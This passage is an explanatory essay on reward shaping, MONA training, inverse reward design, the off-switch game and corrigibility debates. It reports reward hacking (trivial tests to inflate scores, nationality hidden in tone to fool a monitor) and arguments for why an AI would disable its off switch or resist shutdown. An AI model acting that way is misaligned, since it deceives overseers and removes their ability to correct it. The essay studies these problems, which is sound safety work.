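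The solution is to subtract the same 3 for every step back. Going forward and back then costs 2, as it did before there was a bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method two decades before Russell's debate with LeCun. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

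to the reward for going from state *s* to state *s*′, where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem is that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

The proof subtracts Φ(*s*) from both sides of the Bellman equation, but adding up the extra rewards also shows why it works. Along an endless path starting at *s*₀, with a discount factor below 1 and bounded potentials, they come to

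(γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + γ(γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + … = −Φ(*s*₀).

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus changes the optimal policy in some environments.

In the kitchen with four states, a reward of 1 per step for standing at the machine kept the robot there forever. A potential of 5 at the machine and 0 everywhere else does not keep it there. Arriving at the machine brings a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, each step of waiting brings 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, and filling the cup brings −5. Discounted back to the desk, the losses after arriving total 4.5 whether the robot waits forever or fills the cup at once. They cancel the bonus, so only the reward for delivering the coffee affects the robot's choice.

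The most helpful potential is the value function. With the kitchen's values as potentials, every correct step of the errand has a total reward of 0 and a step spent waiting at the machine has −0.9, so the robot can detect its mistake immediately, without having to learn what happens later. Rewarding changes in value, with the right discount, guides an agent to the goal, whereas rewarding a state's value can trap it. But the guidance has to be accurate. Marklund and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Knox and others in which agents performed poorly when a learned reward only approximated this kind of signal.

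Designers rarely know the exact values, but an estimate can also speed up learning. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues gave an agent the task of collecting four flags in order and then reaching a goal. They based the potential on the number of flags collected and a guess at how many steps the whole trip would take. If the guess was 40, each flag raised the potential by 8. Collecting a flag therefore earned a bonus, but the bonus couldn't change which policy was best.

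Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses updates its estimates in the same way as one that has no bonuses but starts with the potentials as its value estimates. A potential therefore works like an initial belief about which subgoals are useful, and experience can correct it, whereas a separate reward stays in the objective whatever the agent learns.

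Potential-based shaping can't repair a proxy reward that conflates means with ends. It leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so if the original reward function makes staying at the coffee machine optimal, staying there remains optimal after shaping. To use shaping safely, the designers need to know the reward for the end and keep it separate from their guesses about the means.

### Looking one step ahead

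An agent should still choose its next step by comparing the values of the states it could reach. In the three-state example with *M* = 100, a robot at the machine can stay, which leads to a state worth about 97.1, or move, which leads to one worth about 99.0. It therefore moves and delivers the coffee, following the best policy. If the robot instead collects these values as rewards at every step, staying earns 97.1 per step, while the intended cycle earns 97.1 + 99.0 in 102 steps, or about 1.9 per step. A robot that maximizes the total reward would then stay at the machine, following the worst policy.

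*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind training method built around this sort of short-sightedness. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to the rewards that follow it, whereas MONA uses only the action's immediate reward plus an approval score, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but its training favours only those whose individual steps the overseer considers worthwhile.

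MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in an unwanted way through several steps that wouldn't have worked separately. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval score equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy, MONA produces an optimal policy. If the score equals that state's value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. MONA therefore needs feedback that accounts for future value, even though such feedback misleads an agent that sums it over time.

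They also prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. A coffee robot trained with MONA would gain nothing from disabling its off switch to protect a later delivery, unless the overseer approved of that step. But it would still have an incentive to make the overseer think well of its actions.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for valid, correct tests and for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better programs.

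In the second setting, the model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, but cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with more doubt, and the monitor didn't detect this. The MONA model's decisions were about as good as possible without using nationality.

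In the third setting, an agent on a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports reference results in which an ordinary agent did this 91.5% of the time and completed the task as intended 7.7% of the time. For MONA the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

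MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step, so the programming model could still have written code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. MONA also limits what an agent can discover. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, once played a move that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, since people could usually detect and correct reward hacking in them.

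The agent's behavior then depends on the overseer's estimates. In the three-state example, delivering is worth only about 2 more than staying at the machine, so an overseer who overrates staying by slightly more than that will keep even the one-step robot there. In the camera experiment, random errors in the approval made good performance harder to reach. The agent could often compensate by looking a few steps further ahead, but looking too far ahead brought back the hack.

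Checking what actually happens after each action can improve the estimates, but it can also undo the protection. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model make a decision from the rewritten text, and based approval on that decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone. The researchers recommend basing approval on whether an action looks useful to the overseer, without using its actual results.

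Heath tried replacing the perfect approval scores in the camera task with learned ones. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour or to a hack, and the approval score was the difference between the two estimates. The best agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might make it more useful or bring the hacking back.

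## A robot that treats a request as evidence of what is wanted

An overseer's approval can make up for a faulty reward function, but someone has to give that approval at every step. Designers can also build a robot that allows for faults in its reward function by treating its stated reward, or an order such as "fetch the coffee", as evidence of what people want. The robot then has to decide what to do in situations the evidence doesn't cover.

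### A reward that worked on the test ground

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests the robot on lawns and dirt paths and adjusts the reward until it behaves well. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function has no sensible score for it. If the robot later comes to lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight in.

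Alice's test ground had no lava, so a reward function that penalized lava would have led to exactly the same behaviour there. Her choice of reward is therefore no evidence of whether she wants the robot to avoid lava, and a robot that knows where she tested the reward function can work this out.

The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on grass. Let *w̃* be the weights Alice wrote down and *w* a guess at the weights she really wants. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that *w̃* produces on the test ground, so that *w*·φ̃ is the true reward for that behaviour if the guess is right. The probability that Alice writes *w̃* is then

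P(*w̃* | *w*) ∝ exp(β *w*·φ̃).

The number β measures how good a designer she is. At β = 0 she picks rewards at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks one that works well on the test ground. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of each guess, given what she wrote:

P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*) exp(β *w*·φ̃) / *Z*(*w*).

P(*w*) is the robot's prior belief, and *Z*(*w*) sums the exponential term over every reward Alice could have written. Without *Z*, a guess that scored all behaviour highly would look likely whatever she wrote. Computing *Z* exactly would mean planning with every possible reward, so the researchers approximate it. In one approximation, the robot works out what it would do on the test ground and treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by Alice.

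### An order given with a full pot in mind

An order works the same way. Suppose someone says "fetch the coffee", imagining a full pot in the kitchen. The pot is empty, and the only coffee left is in a jar with a colleague's name on it. The requester may be happy for the robot to use the jar, or may be mortified if it did.

The requester imagined a kitchen where the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. The only other order they might have given is "fetch the tea". The example uses a β of 0.5 and the invented prior beliefs in the table.

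| What the requester wants | Belief before the order | Chance of saying "fetch the coffee" | Belief after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, and the jar is fine | 0.45 | 0.993 | 0.894 |
| Coffee, but not from the jar | 0.05 | 0.993 | 0.099 |
| Tea | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The order almost rules out tea, but it leaves the odds on the jar at nine to one. If the requester had been looking at the empty pot and the jar while speaking, the same words would have been strong evidence that using the jar was fine. The robot therefore needs to know what the requester had in mind as well as what they said.

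### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their co-authors give the robot a cautious way to act on these beliefs. It draws a sample of weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … from them and chooses the path ξ with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ *w*ᵢ·φ(ξ),

where φ(ξ) stands for the features of the path. If using the jar is worth 10 when the requester doesn't mind and −30 when they do, its worst case is −30. Coming back empty-handed is worth 0 in every case, so the robot comes back empty-handed.

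This rule needs a reference point that has the same value under every guess, which here is coming back with nothing. Without one, adding a constant to a feature could change the robot's choice, even though it would make no difference to Alice. In a preliminary comparison, the best reference point was the average behaviour on the test ground. The robot also did better when it took the worst case separately at each step. The sample then only had to include one set of weights that penalized lava, whereas judging whole paths required a single set that gave a low value to every kind of ground at once.

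The main experiment used small grid maps. The test ground was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the maps the robot faced later were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers counted how many runs touched lava. In two easier versions, the robot had a direct indicator for each type of ground. One version only added lava. In the other, two sensors whose readings had always matched gave different readings on lava, one indicating the target and the other indicating grass.

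In two harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava and saw each square only as 50 numbers. The designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and either fitted a reward to 1,000 example squares or first trained a classifier to label the ground. Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which had labels only for dirt, grass and target and could label a lava square as the target.

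The cautious robot also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and such a robot would similarly walk past a new coffee machine in the hall. The method also depends on the robot's guesses including something close to the true reward. The researchers expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice wants an assistant that buys flights, and she would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, but doesn't notice that she has left her dislike of overnight flights out of the reward. The assistant later buys an overnight flight because it is cheaper. Inverse reward design can't prevent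 this, because it learns from Alice's reward only that the $7 flight was best. With the new method, Alice is also asked to choose between two rewards, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

The assistant asks the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning one whose answer Alice can predict but the assistant can't. Asking simulated designers to compare small sets of rewards led to better choices in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, even when the questions were chosen at random. Choosing the questions by information gain helped further. Real designers might find it hard to compare two rewards that both lead to bad behavior.

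### Why uncertainty alone changes nothing

Most agents in this field maximize expected reward instead of planning for the worst case. Suppose such a robot can't ask about the jar or find out anything more. Ignoring the small chance of tea, using the jar is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30) = 6, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the robot uses the jar. A robot certain that using the jar was worth 6 would do the same.

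If the robot gives probability *p*ᵢ to the reward function *r*ᵢ, any plan's expected total reward is the sum of *p*ᵢ times the plan's total under *r*ᵢ. The order of adding doesn't matter, so this equals the plan's total under the single reward function *r̄* = Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. So an uncertain robot that can't learn more about the reward function behaves exactly like a robot with the fixed reward *r̄*.

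That is the basis of an objection to the request robot. Even if a general-purpose servant is bound to be unsure what an order means, it could weight each interpretation by its probability and maximize the weighted total. Like the coffee robot, it would then have a fixed objective and the same reason to lock the kitchen door.

The objection is correct if the servant can't learn anything that would change its choice. But suppose it can ask the requester, who knows whether using the jar is all right. The answer is yes with probability 0.9, in which case the servant earns 10, and otherwise it does nothing. Asking first is therefore worth 9, compared with 6 for going ahead. The servant still maximizes a weighted total, but some of its plans now depend on the answer, and no single fixed reward for using the jar captures what the answer is worth.

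The value of asking is the expected value of choosing after the answer minus the value of the best choice now. Here it is 9 − 6 = 3. It is zero if every answer would lead to the same action. For example, if using the jar were worth 2 in the bad case, the robot would use it whatever the answer and have no reason to ask.

### The off switch as an answer

In the off-switch game, where the robot can act and get *U*, switch itself off and get 0, or defer to a person, the person's decision can be an answer of this kind. Suppose the person knows *U* and switches the robot off only if *U* is negative. Deferring is then worth the average of whichever is larger, *U* or 0. The robot's incentive to defer is

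Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

With *U* = 10 at probability 0.9 and *U* = −30 at probability 0.1, this is 9 − 6 = 3.

| The robot's choice | Informed person | Person who flips a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 6 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 9 | 3 |

The gain of 3 is the expected loss that the informed person prevents (0.1 × 30). The coin prevents that loss half the time, but it also stops half of the good plans, so deferring to it is worth only half of 6. The robot would therefore rather disable a switch that a coin controls, as the coffee robot would.

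Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, whereas a robot rewarded for accepting shutdown might provoke people into pressing the switch.

The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the jar is fine, acting is worth 9.6 and deferring 9.9, a gain of only 0.3. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant might book Alice an expensive hotel. The assistant's estimate of the booking's worth to her ranges from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so even a slight inconvenience from asking could make booking at once the better choice.

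### People who make mistakes

Real people fall between the informed person and the coin. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) calculate what deferring is worth for any rate of mistakes in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. In the jar example, good plans contribute 9 to the average and bad plans −3. If the person decides correctly with probability *a* in both cases, deferring is worth 9*a* − 3(1 − *a*) = 12*a* − 3. That is 7.8 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 6 for someone who is right 75% of the time. Below 75%, the robot does better by ignoring the person. If the robot is 99% sure of its plan, deferring is better only when the person is right more than about 97% of the time.

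But people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who lets the plan go ahead with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*U*/τ)), where τ measures how noisy the person's decisions are. In the jar example, deferring is worth about 7.9 at τ = 5, 6.4 at τ = 10 and 5.1 at τ = 20. The robot stops deferring once τ rises a little above 12.

They also derive a general formula. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and π(*U*) is the probability that the person lets the plan go ahead, then

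Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*),

where *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. The first grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision responds to *U*. The researchers' example of a case where the second term wins is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it has to do, the toddler doesn't, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

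Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about people's wishes can't pick a plan worth proposing. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Neth adds that the robot may mishear the answer. In the hotel example, if the assistant confuses yes and no with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so an error rate of about 1.2% is enough to make it book without asking. Neth also points out that some agents don't value information at all. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximizes expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn.

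The cautious planner from the lava experiment shows how this can happen. If it asks about the jar, the worst case is a "no", which leaves it with 0, the same as doing nothing, so it has no reason to ask. If there is any chance of mishearing the answer, the worst case is −30, and it prefers not to ask. Worst-case planning therefore removes the robot's incentive to find out what people want, even though it keeps the robot out of the lava.

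### A robot that is sure of the wrong thing

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that these results assume the robot's beliefs contain no serious mistakes. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader model in which a robot tries to maximize a person's reward without knowing what it is. Suppose a programmer leaves out the possibility that anyone could mind about the jar. The robot is then certain that *U* = 10, and when the requester reaches for the switch, it can only conclude that they have made a mistake.

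In Carey's games, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases the reward function has a sign error, so the robot scores the −50 as 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of all cases this results in −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown option doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects 54 from carrying on.

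A robot with a hard-coded rule to obey shutdown orders does better. The person can recommend the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot ignores the advice. This yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the rule applies if it can, which makes the average negative again. Giving the robot the same reward for shutting down as for carrying on works if avoiding the switch lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding it raises the reward even slightly.

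Disobedience isn't always a fault, though. *The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes to Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell (*Should Robots be Obedient?*) the argument that a robot with a good model of people's preferences can serve them better by not following every order literally, because people sometimes give bad orders. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown order is desirable or a flaw.

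The case for letting the robot use its judgement is good for ordinary advice, but Carey's argument seems stronger for an off switch, because people need the switch most when the robot's model is wrong, and the robot can't tell on its own that it is wrong. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one small, verified piece of code instead of on all the robot's beliefs. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL robot will shut down when it should, but the proof assumes, among other things, that people never ask for shutdown unnecessarily and that the robot knows what they have observed.

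### A robot that has learned all it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection applies even to a robot that starts with plenty of doubt. Suppose the robot can read the office chat and learn for certain whether the requester would mind about the jar. Disabling the switch, reading the chat and then deciding is worth 9, while deferring to someone who is right 90% of the time is worth 7.8, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information.

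Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the general argument. An AI thinks that one of three utility functions is the right one and starts to pursue the first. When it sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, it concludes that the first was wrong and gives the other two a probability of one half each. If its best compromise between those two would score 40 and people left to themselves would score 60, it lets them shut it down. But the AI may expect that, if it avoids shutdown, it can learn which function is right and then pursue that one. If this would score 90, it resists shutdown.

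If designers try to give the AI doubts that no evidence can settle, it acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, which is again a fixed objective. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that is certain it should fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and unsure only which colour that is.

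One can reply that if the AI's possibilities include what people really want, and it learns correctly, then it stops deferring only once it knows what to do. Arbital grants that designers who could guarantee this would have solved most of the problem. The objection therefore matters mainly when the AI would learn the wrong thing, as in Carey's case. Arbital adds that a large initial uncertainty isn't enough, since an AI that can foresee its later confidence may act on it early. A household robot is in a milder position because it has a reason to keep asking as long as asking the requester is quicker and more reliable than anything it could find out alone.

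### Preferences sent as messages

In the original game, the robot's beliefs are given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the robot learns them from a message listing the person's choices. In the paper's example, someone trying to perfect a risotto tells the robot their preferences between different amounts of butter. The robot estimates their taste, then decides whether to use a new recipe, keep the old one or let the person decide.

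As in the earlier results, deferring is always best for an unsure robot if the person chooses perfectly, and a robot that is certain never defers to a person who sometimes errs. The researchers also add a penalty for each message. A robot that is certain then never defers even to a perfect person, since asking incurs the penalty and the answer can't improve its choice. A requester who gets annoyed by questions therefore gives the robot a reason to stop asking.

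In each of 1,000 simulations, the robot received 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and their choice among three approximations made little difference. But the simulated people came from the same distribution that the robot used as its prior, so the experiment doesn't address Carey's objection.

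A robot may also learn to ask without being uncertain about preferences. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the robot learns from its rewards when to act alone and when to ask. The off-switch game is a special case of this setup, with a single decision and a person who always checks.

### What requesters take for granted

The robot may be unsure what the requester wants, but the requester may also be wrong about what the robot can do. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) treats a reward as someone's attempt to get the robot to meet certain expectations, such as reaching one state and avoiding another. The reward is misspecified if a policy that is optimal for the robot violates any of these expectations.

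Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example with two switches, one that leads to a safe state and one that leads to an unsafe state. The person has mixed them up, so any reward that makes sense to the person leads the robot to the unsafe state. They conclude that there may be no single true reward for the robot to infer, and they see this as a problem for inverse reward design. But the example works only if the reward is for pressing a switch, which is a means of reaching the safe state. A reward for reaching the safe state itself would lead the robot there whichever switch the person had in mind.

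Their method works out what the person might have expected. It treats a state as possibly forbidden if no optimal plan in the person's picture of the task visits it, and as a possible goal if every optimal plan does. The robot looks for a plan that avoids all the possibly forbidden states and visits all the possible goals, and asks the person only if it can't find one. Suppose the person expects the robot to take the corridor and doesn't know that the robot can open the door to the meeting room. If the corridor is free, the robot takes it without asking. If the corridor is blocked, the robot asks whether it has to stay out of the meeting room.

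In tests on five kinds of grid, the robot needed about 1 to 14 questions on average and violated no expectations. A version of inverse reward design violated about 1 to 6. But that version left out the original's inference step and couldn't ask questions, so the comparison mostly shows the value of asking. The robot's method also assumes that it already knows how the person understands the task.

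Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, relax that assumption by letting the robot consider many pictures of the task that the person might have. Their example is a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum and doesn't know that the city has a metro. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, and may be looking forward to it, but doesn't mention it because every route they can imagine goes that way. The robot treats the points that all of those routes pass through as candidates for unstated subgoals.

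The robot asks questions only if it can't fit all the candidates into one plan, and it begins with any that it can't reach at all. On the smallest grids, it needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 if it asked about every candidate. On the largest grids, it needed about 3 instead of about 12 in three of the four environments. The users were again simulated.

Tulli and colleagues penalize questions so heavily that the robot never asks one merely to find a shorter route. Suppose the walk takes 40 minutes and the metro 15, and there is a 20% chance that the tourist cares about the sights. The walk is acceptable either way, so the robot chooses it without asking. A question would take the tourist a few seconds to answer and would have an 80% chance of saving 25 minutes, which is 20 minutes on average.

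## A kitchen in which every task serves a shared goal

The tourist's robot has to ask about unstated wishes because it can't learn them any other way. But some unstated conditions follow from an errand's purpose. A robot going out for milk so that someone can have coffee doesn't need to be told not to knock over the coffee machine on its way to the door. In January 2025, the AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* that conditions like this could be the basis for a much safer kind of AI.

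### From one cake to a restaurant

Their first example is a baker who wants to bake one chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. If the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, the baker has lost nothing. But the baker has no cocoa and first has to go to the supermarket. Melting the oven or smashing the eggs in the rush to get there would be a bad mistake, because the baker still needs them to make the cake. The terminal goal of baking the cake puts no limit on what the baker may wreck, while the instrumental goal of getting cocoa comes with an implicit constraint not to make the other steps much harder.

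In the second example, a chef cares only about a restaurant's long-term success, and a customer orders a chocolate cake. The cake is now an instrumental goal too. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense to save ingredients and look after tools that their orders might require.

A cook who shares the kitchen has another reason to be predictable. Suppose putting the eggs back takes ten seconds, while leaving them somewhere odd makes the next cook search for a minute. Putting them back saves time on average if the chance that someone will need them is more than one in six.

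Clean plates, counter space and money are useful for almost any dish. The usual worry about instrumental convergence is that an agent will seize such resources before anyone else can. Wentworth and Lorell argue that this chef would instead leave them for the other cooks, and would clean a counter when well placed to do so, because the other cooks' dishes serve the same goal. They think this behavior looks a lot like corrigibility.

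### A price on eggs

The essay leaves the exact form of these constraints to later research, but a small case is easy to write down. Let *xᵢ* be the way a cook makes dish *i*, *vᵢ*(*xᵢ*) what the dish is worth to the restaurant, and *eᵢ*(*xᵢ*) the number of eggs it uses. With *E* eggs in the kitchen, the restaurant's problem is to

maximize Σ *vᵢ*(*xᵢ*) subject to Σ *eᵢ*(*xᵢ*) ≤ *E*.

The cook making the cake can't solve this without knowing about every other dish. The restaurant could give that cook a constraint, such as "use at most three eggs". Or it could set a price *p* per egg and have the cook maximize

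*v*(*x*) − *p* *e*(*x*).

The right price is what one more egg would add to the other dishes. In mathematics, this *p* is called a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose there are six eggs to split between the cake and an omelette. With one, two, three, four or five eggs, the omelette is worth 7, 12, 15, 17 or 18 respectively, and a sixth egg adds nothing.

| Eggs in the cake | Worth of the cake | Worth of the omelette from the rest | Total | Cake's score at a price of 2.5 |
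|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 18 | 26 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 17 | 31 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 | 15 | 33 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 12 | 32 | 10 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 28 | 8.5 |

A cook who cares only about the cake uses five eggs. If eggs have a price of 2.5, that cook and the one making the omelette each use three, which is the best outcome for the restaurant, and neither needs to know what the other is making.

If someone drops two eggs, a price of 4.5 leads each cook to use two. If the customer cancels the omelette, the price falls to 0 and the cake gets its five eggs. A fixed limit of three would be wrong in both cases. Prices can also allow for orders that haven't arrived. If there is only a 60% chance that anyone will order the omelette, the best price is about 1.9, so the cook puts four eggs in the cake and saves two.

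A price represents the effect of a subtask's choice on everything outside the subtask. That information was missing when the subtask for leaving a room chose the near door. Pricing also shows that an instrumental goal is friendly to other goals only because of the higher goal it serves. Before the cake goes in, the oven's price is the full value of the cake, and once the cake is done, the price is zero. A chef cooking the last meal before the restaurant closes for good would have as little reason as the baker to spare the oven. One commenter on the essay explained the cake example similarly, saying that a higher goal usually produces several subgoals, none of them important enough to override the others.

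### Where prices break down

Another commenter imagined an AI that controls many robots but can't plan all their movements jointly. It could run an internal market, with prices for iron ore and robot-hours, and sell itself pollution allowances. A reply gave the underlying theorem, which is that every problem of allocating resources has a "dual" problem of valuing them, and under certain conditions the two have the same optimum. *Competitive Equilibrium in Unit Demand Markets* (2025), a set of lecture notes, applies this duality to markets in which each buyer can use only one item.

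The reply named two conditions, that having more of a good is never worse and that nobody's demand depends on what others have. Luxury handbags violate the second condition. A rich person buys one, a poorer person copies them, both lose interest in turn, and the bag becomes exclusive again. No price stops this cycle. If people value each of two social media platforms more when others use it, there are two solutions, because a high enough price on either platform moves everybody to the other.

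Those two conditions aren't quite enough, because some tasks are all or nothing. Suppose two soufflés are worth 20 each, each fails with fewer than four eggs, and the kitchen has six. Both cooks want four eggs if the price per egg is below 5, and neither wants any if it is above 5, so someone has to decide which soufflé to make.

Some effects are also too hard to quantify. One commenter gave the example of damage to an AI's reputation among people who react to it in complicated ways. In such cases, it may be better to stay close to cautious behaviour and consider each exception separately.

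Even with correct prices, harming other tasks can serve the shared goal. A commenter pointed out that restaurants sometimes close for renovation, which makes every cook's task impossible for a while. If closing for 14 days makes every later day worth a tenth more, the restaurant makes up the loss 140 days after reopening, and closing serves the shared goal if the restaurant stays open longer than that.

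### Cooks and outsiders

Max Harms, another alignment researcher, agreed that a process working on a subgoal tends to resemble a corrigible agent, because whatever pursues the main goal needs to be able to change or abort its parts. An agent won't want to build itself "incorrigible limbs". But Harms objected that the cooks cooperate because they share an end. Two agents who know they share an end will coordinate and make their actions clear anyway, so the idea of an instrumental goal adds nothing. Harms cares about whether an AI can remain like a limb once it is far more powerful than the people supervising it.

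In a formal model by the economist Joshua Gans, an AI that makes paperclips may refrain from developing power-seeking capabilities, because they would pose the same control problem for the AI as AIs pose for people. This gives the AI a reason to control any helpers it creates, but not to let people control it. The definition of a "recursively corrigible" goal in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) requires both. Such a goal must be corrigible itself and give an agent reason to create only agents whose goals are recursively corrigible too.

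Agents can sometimes coordinate without a shared end. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Szentes, 2024) models an economy of machines that build other machines. Market prices would allocate resources efficiently there, as they do among self-interested people, if humans could understand and predict every machine exactly. But a market protects only those who own something and can make others pay for it. One commenter on the restaurant essay noted that its argument fails once an agent has a decisive advantage over everyone else, since it can then take the eggs without paying. Another thought it fails in law enforcement and war, where each side has to guard its plans against sabotage.

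The constraints on the kitchen's tasks protect the restaurant. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the chef might be perfectly happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. A neighbour's blocked drain matters to the chef only if it loses the restaurant customers. An inspector who comes to close the kitchen is an obstacle to the restaurant's long-term success, so the chef has the usual instrumental reason to keep the kitchen open. A cook's willingness to drop the cake when the restaurant no longer needs it doesn't make the chef willing to let the restaurant close.

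A mistake in the shared goal affects every task through the prices. Suppose the omelette is for the staff, but the restaurant's accounts include only what customers eat. The price of eggs is then 0, the cake gets five, and the true total is 28 instead of 33, even though every cook has followed the accounts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues more generally that trying to avoid dangerous instrumental goals leads back to the problem of specifying the main goal correctly.

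Counting other people's goals is not enough either, because an agent can change them. If the cook making the cake talks the staff out of wanting omelettes, the value of leaving eggs for them correctly falls to 0. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* says it is very hard to find a principled line between this sort of manipulation and honest advice.

### No goal at the top

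Wentworth and Lorell hope instrumental convergence can also keep a cook from interfering with people who don't share the kitchen's goal. If nearly everyone's plans need plates, counter space and money, a cook who avoids interfering with those will seldom get in anyone's way, whatever they want. An agent that did this across the whole world might not need a terminal goal. It has to handle instrumental goals anyway, so its top-level goals could be instrumental too.

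Harms predicted that such an agent would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and saw no reason for it to respect agents with other goals. If it had money, Harms asked, who else would get to spend it? Wentworth replied that the idea was about subgoals, not the subagents Harms had in mind. Each subgoal is an optimization problem with constraints that keep it from interfering with other subgoals, and the hope is that roughly the same constraints appear under many terminal goals. The agent could then keep the constraints and drop the terminal goal. It might build plenty of batteries, but only where this didn't interfere with other plans, and it would make them easy for others to use.

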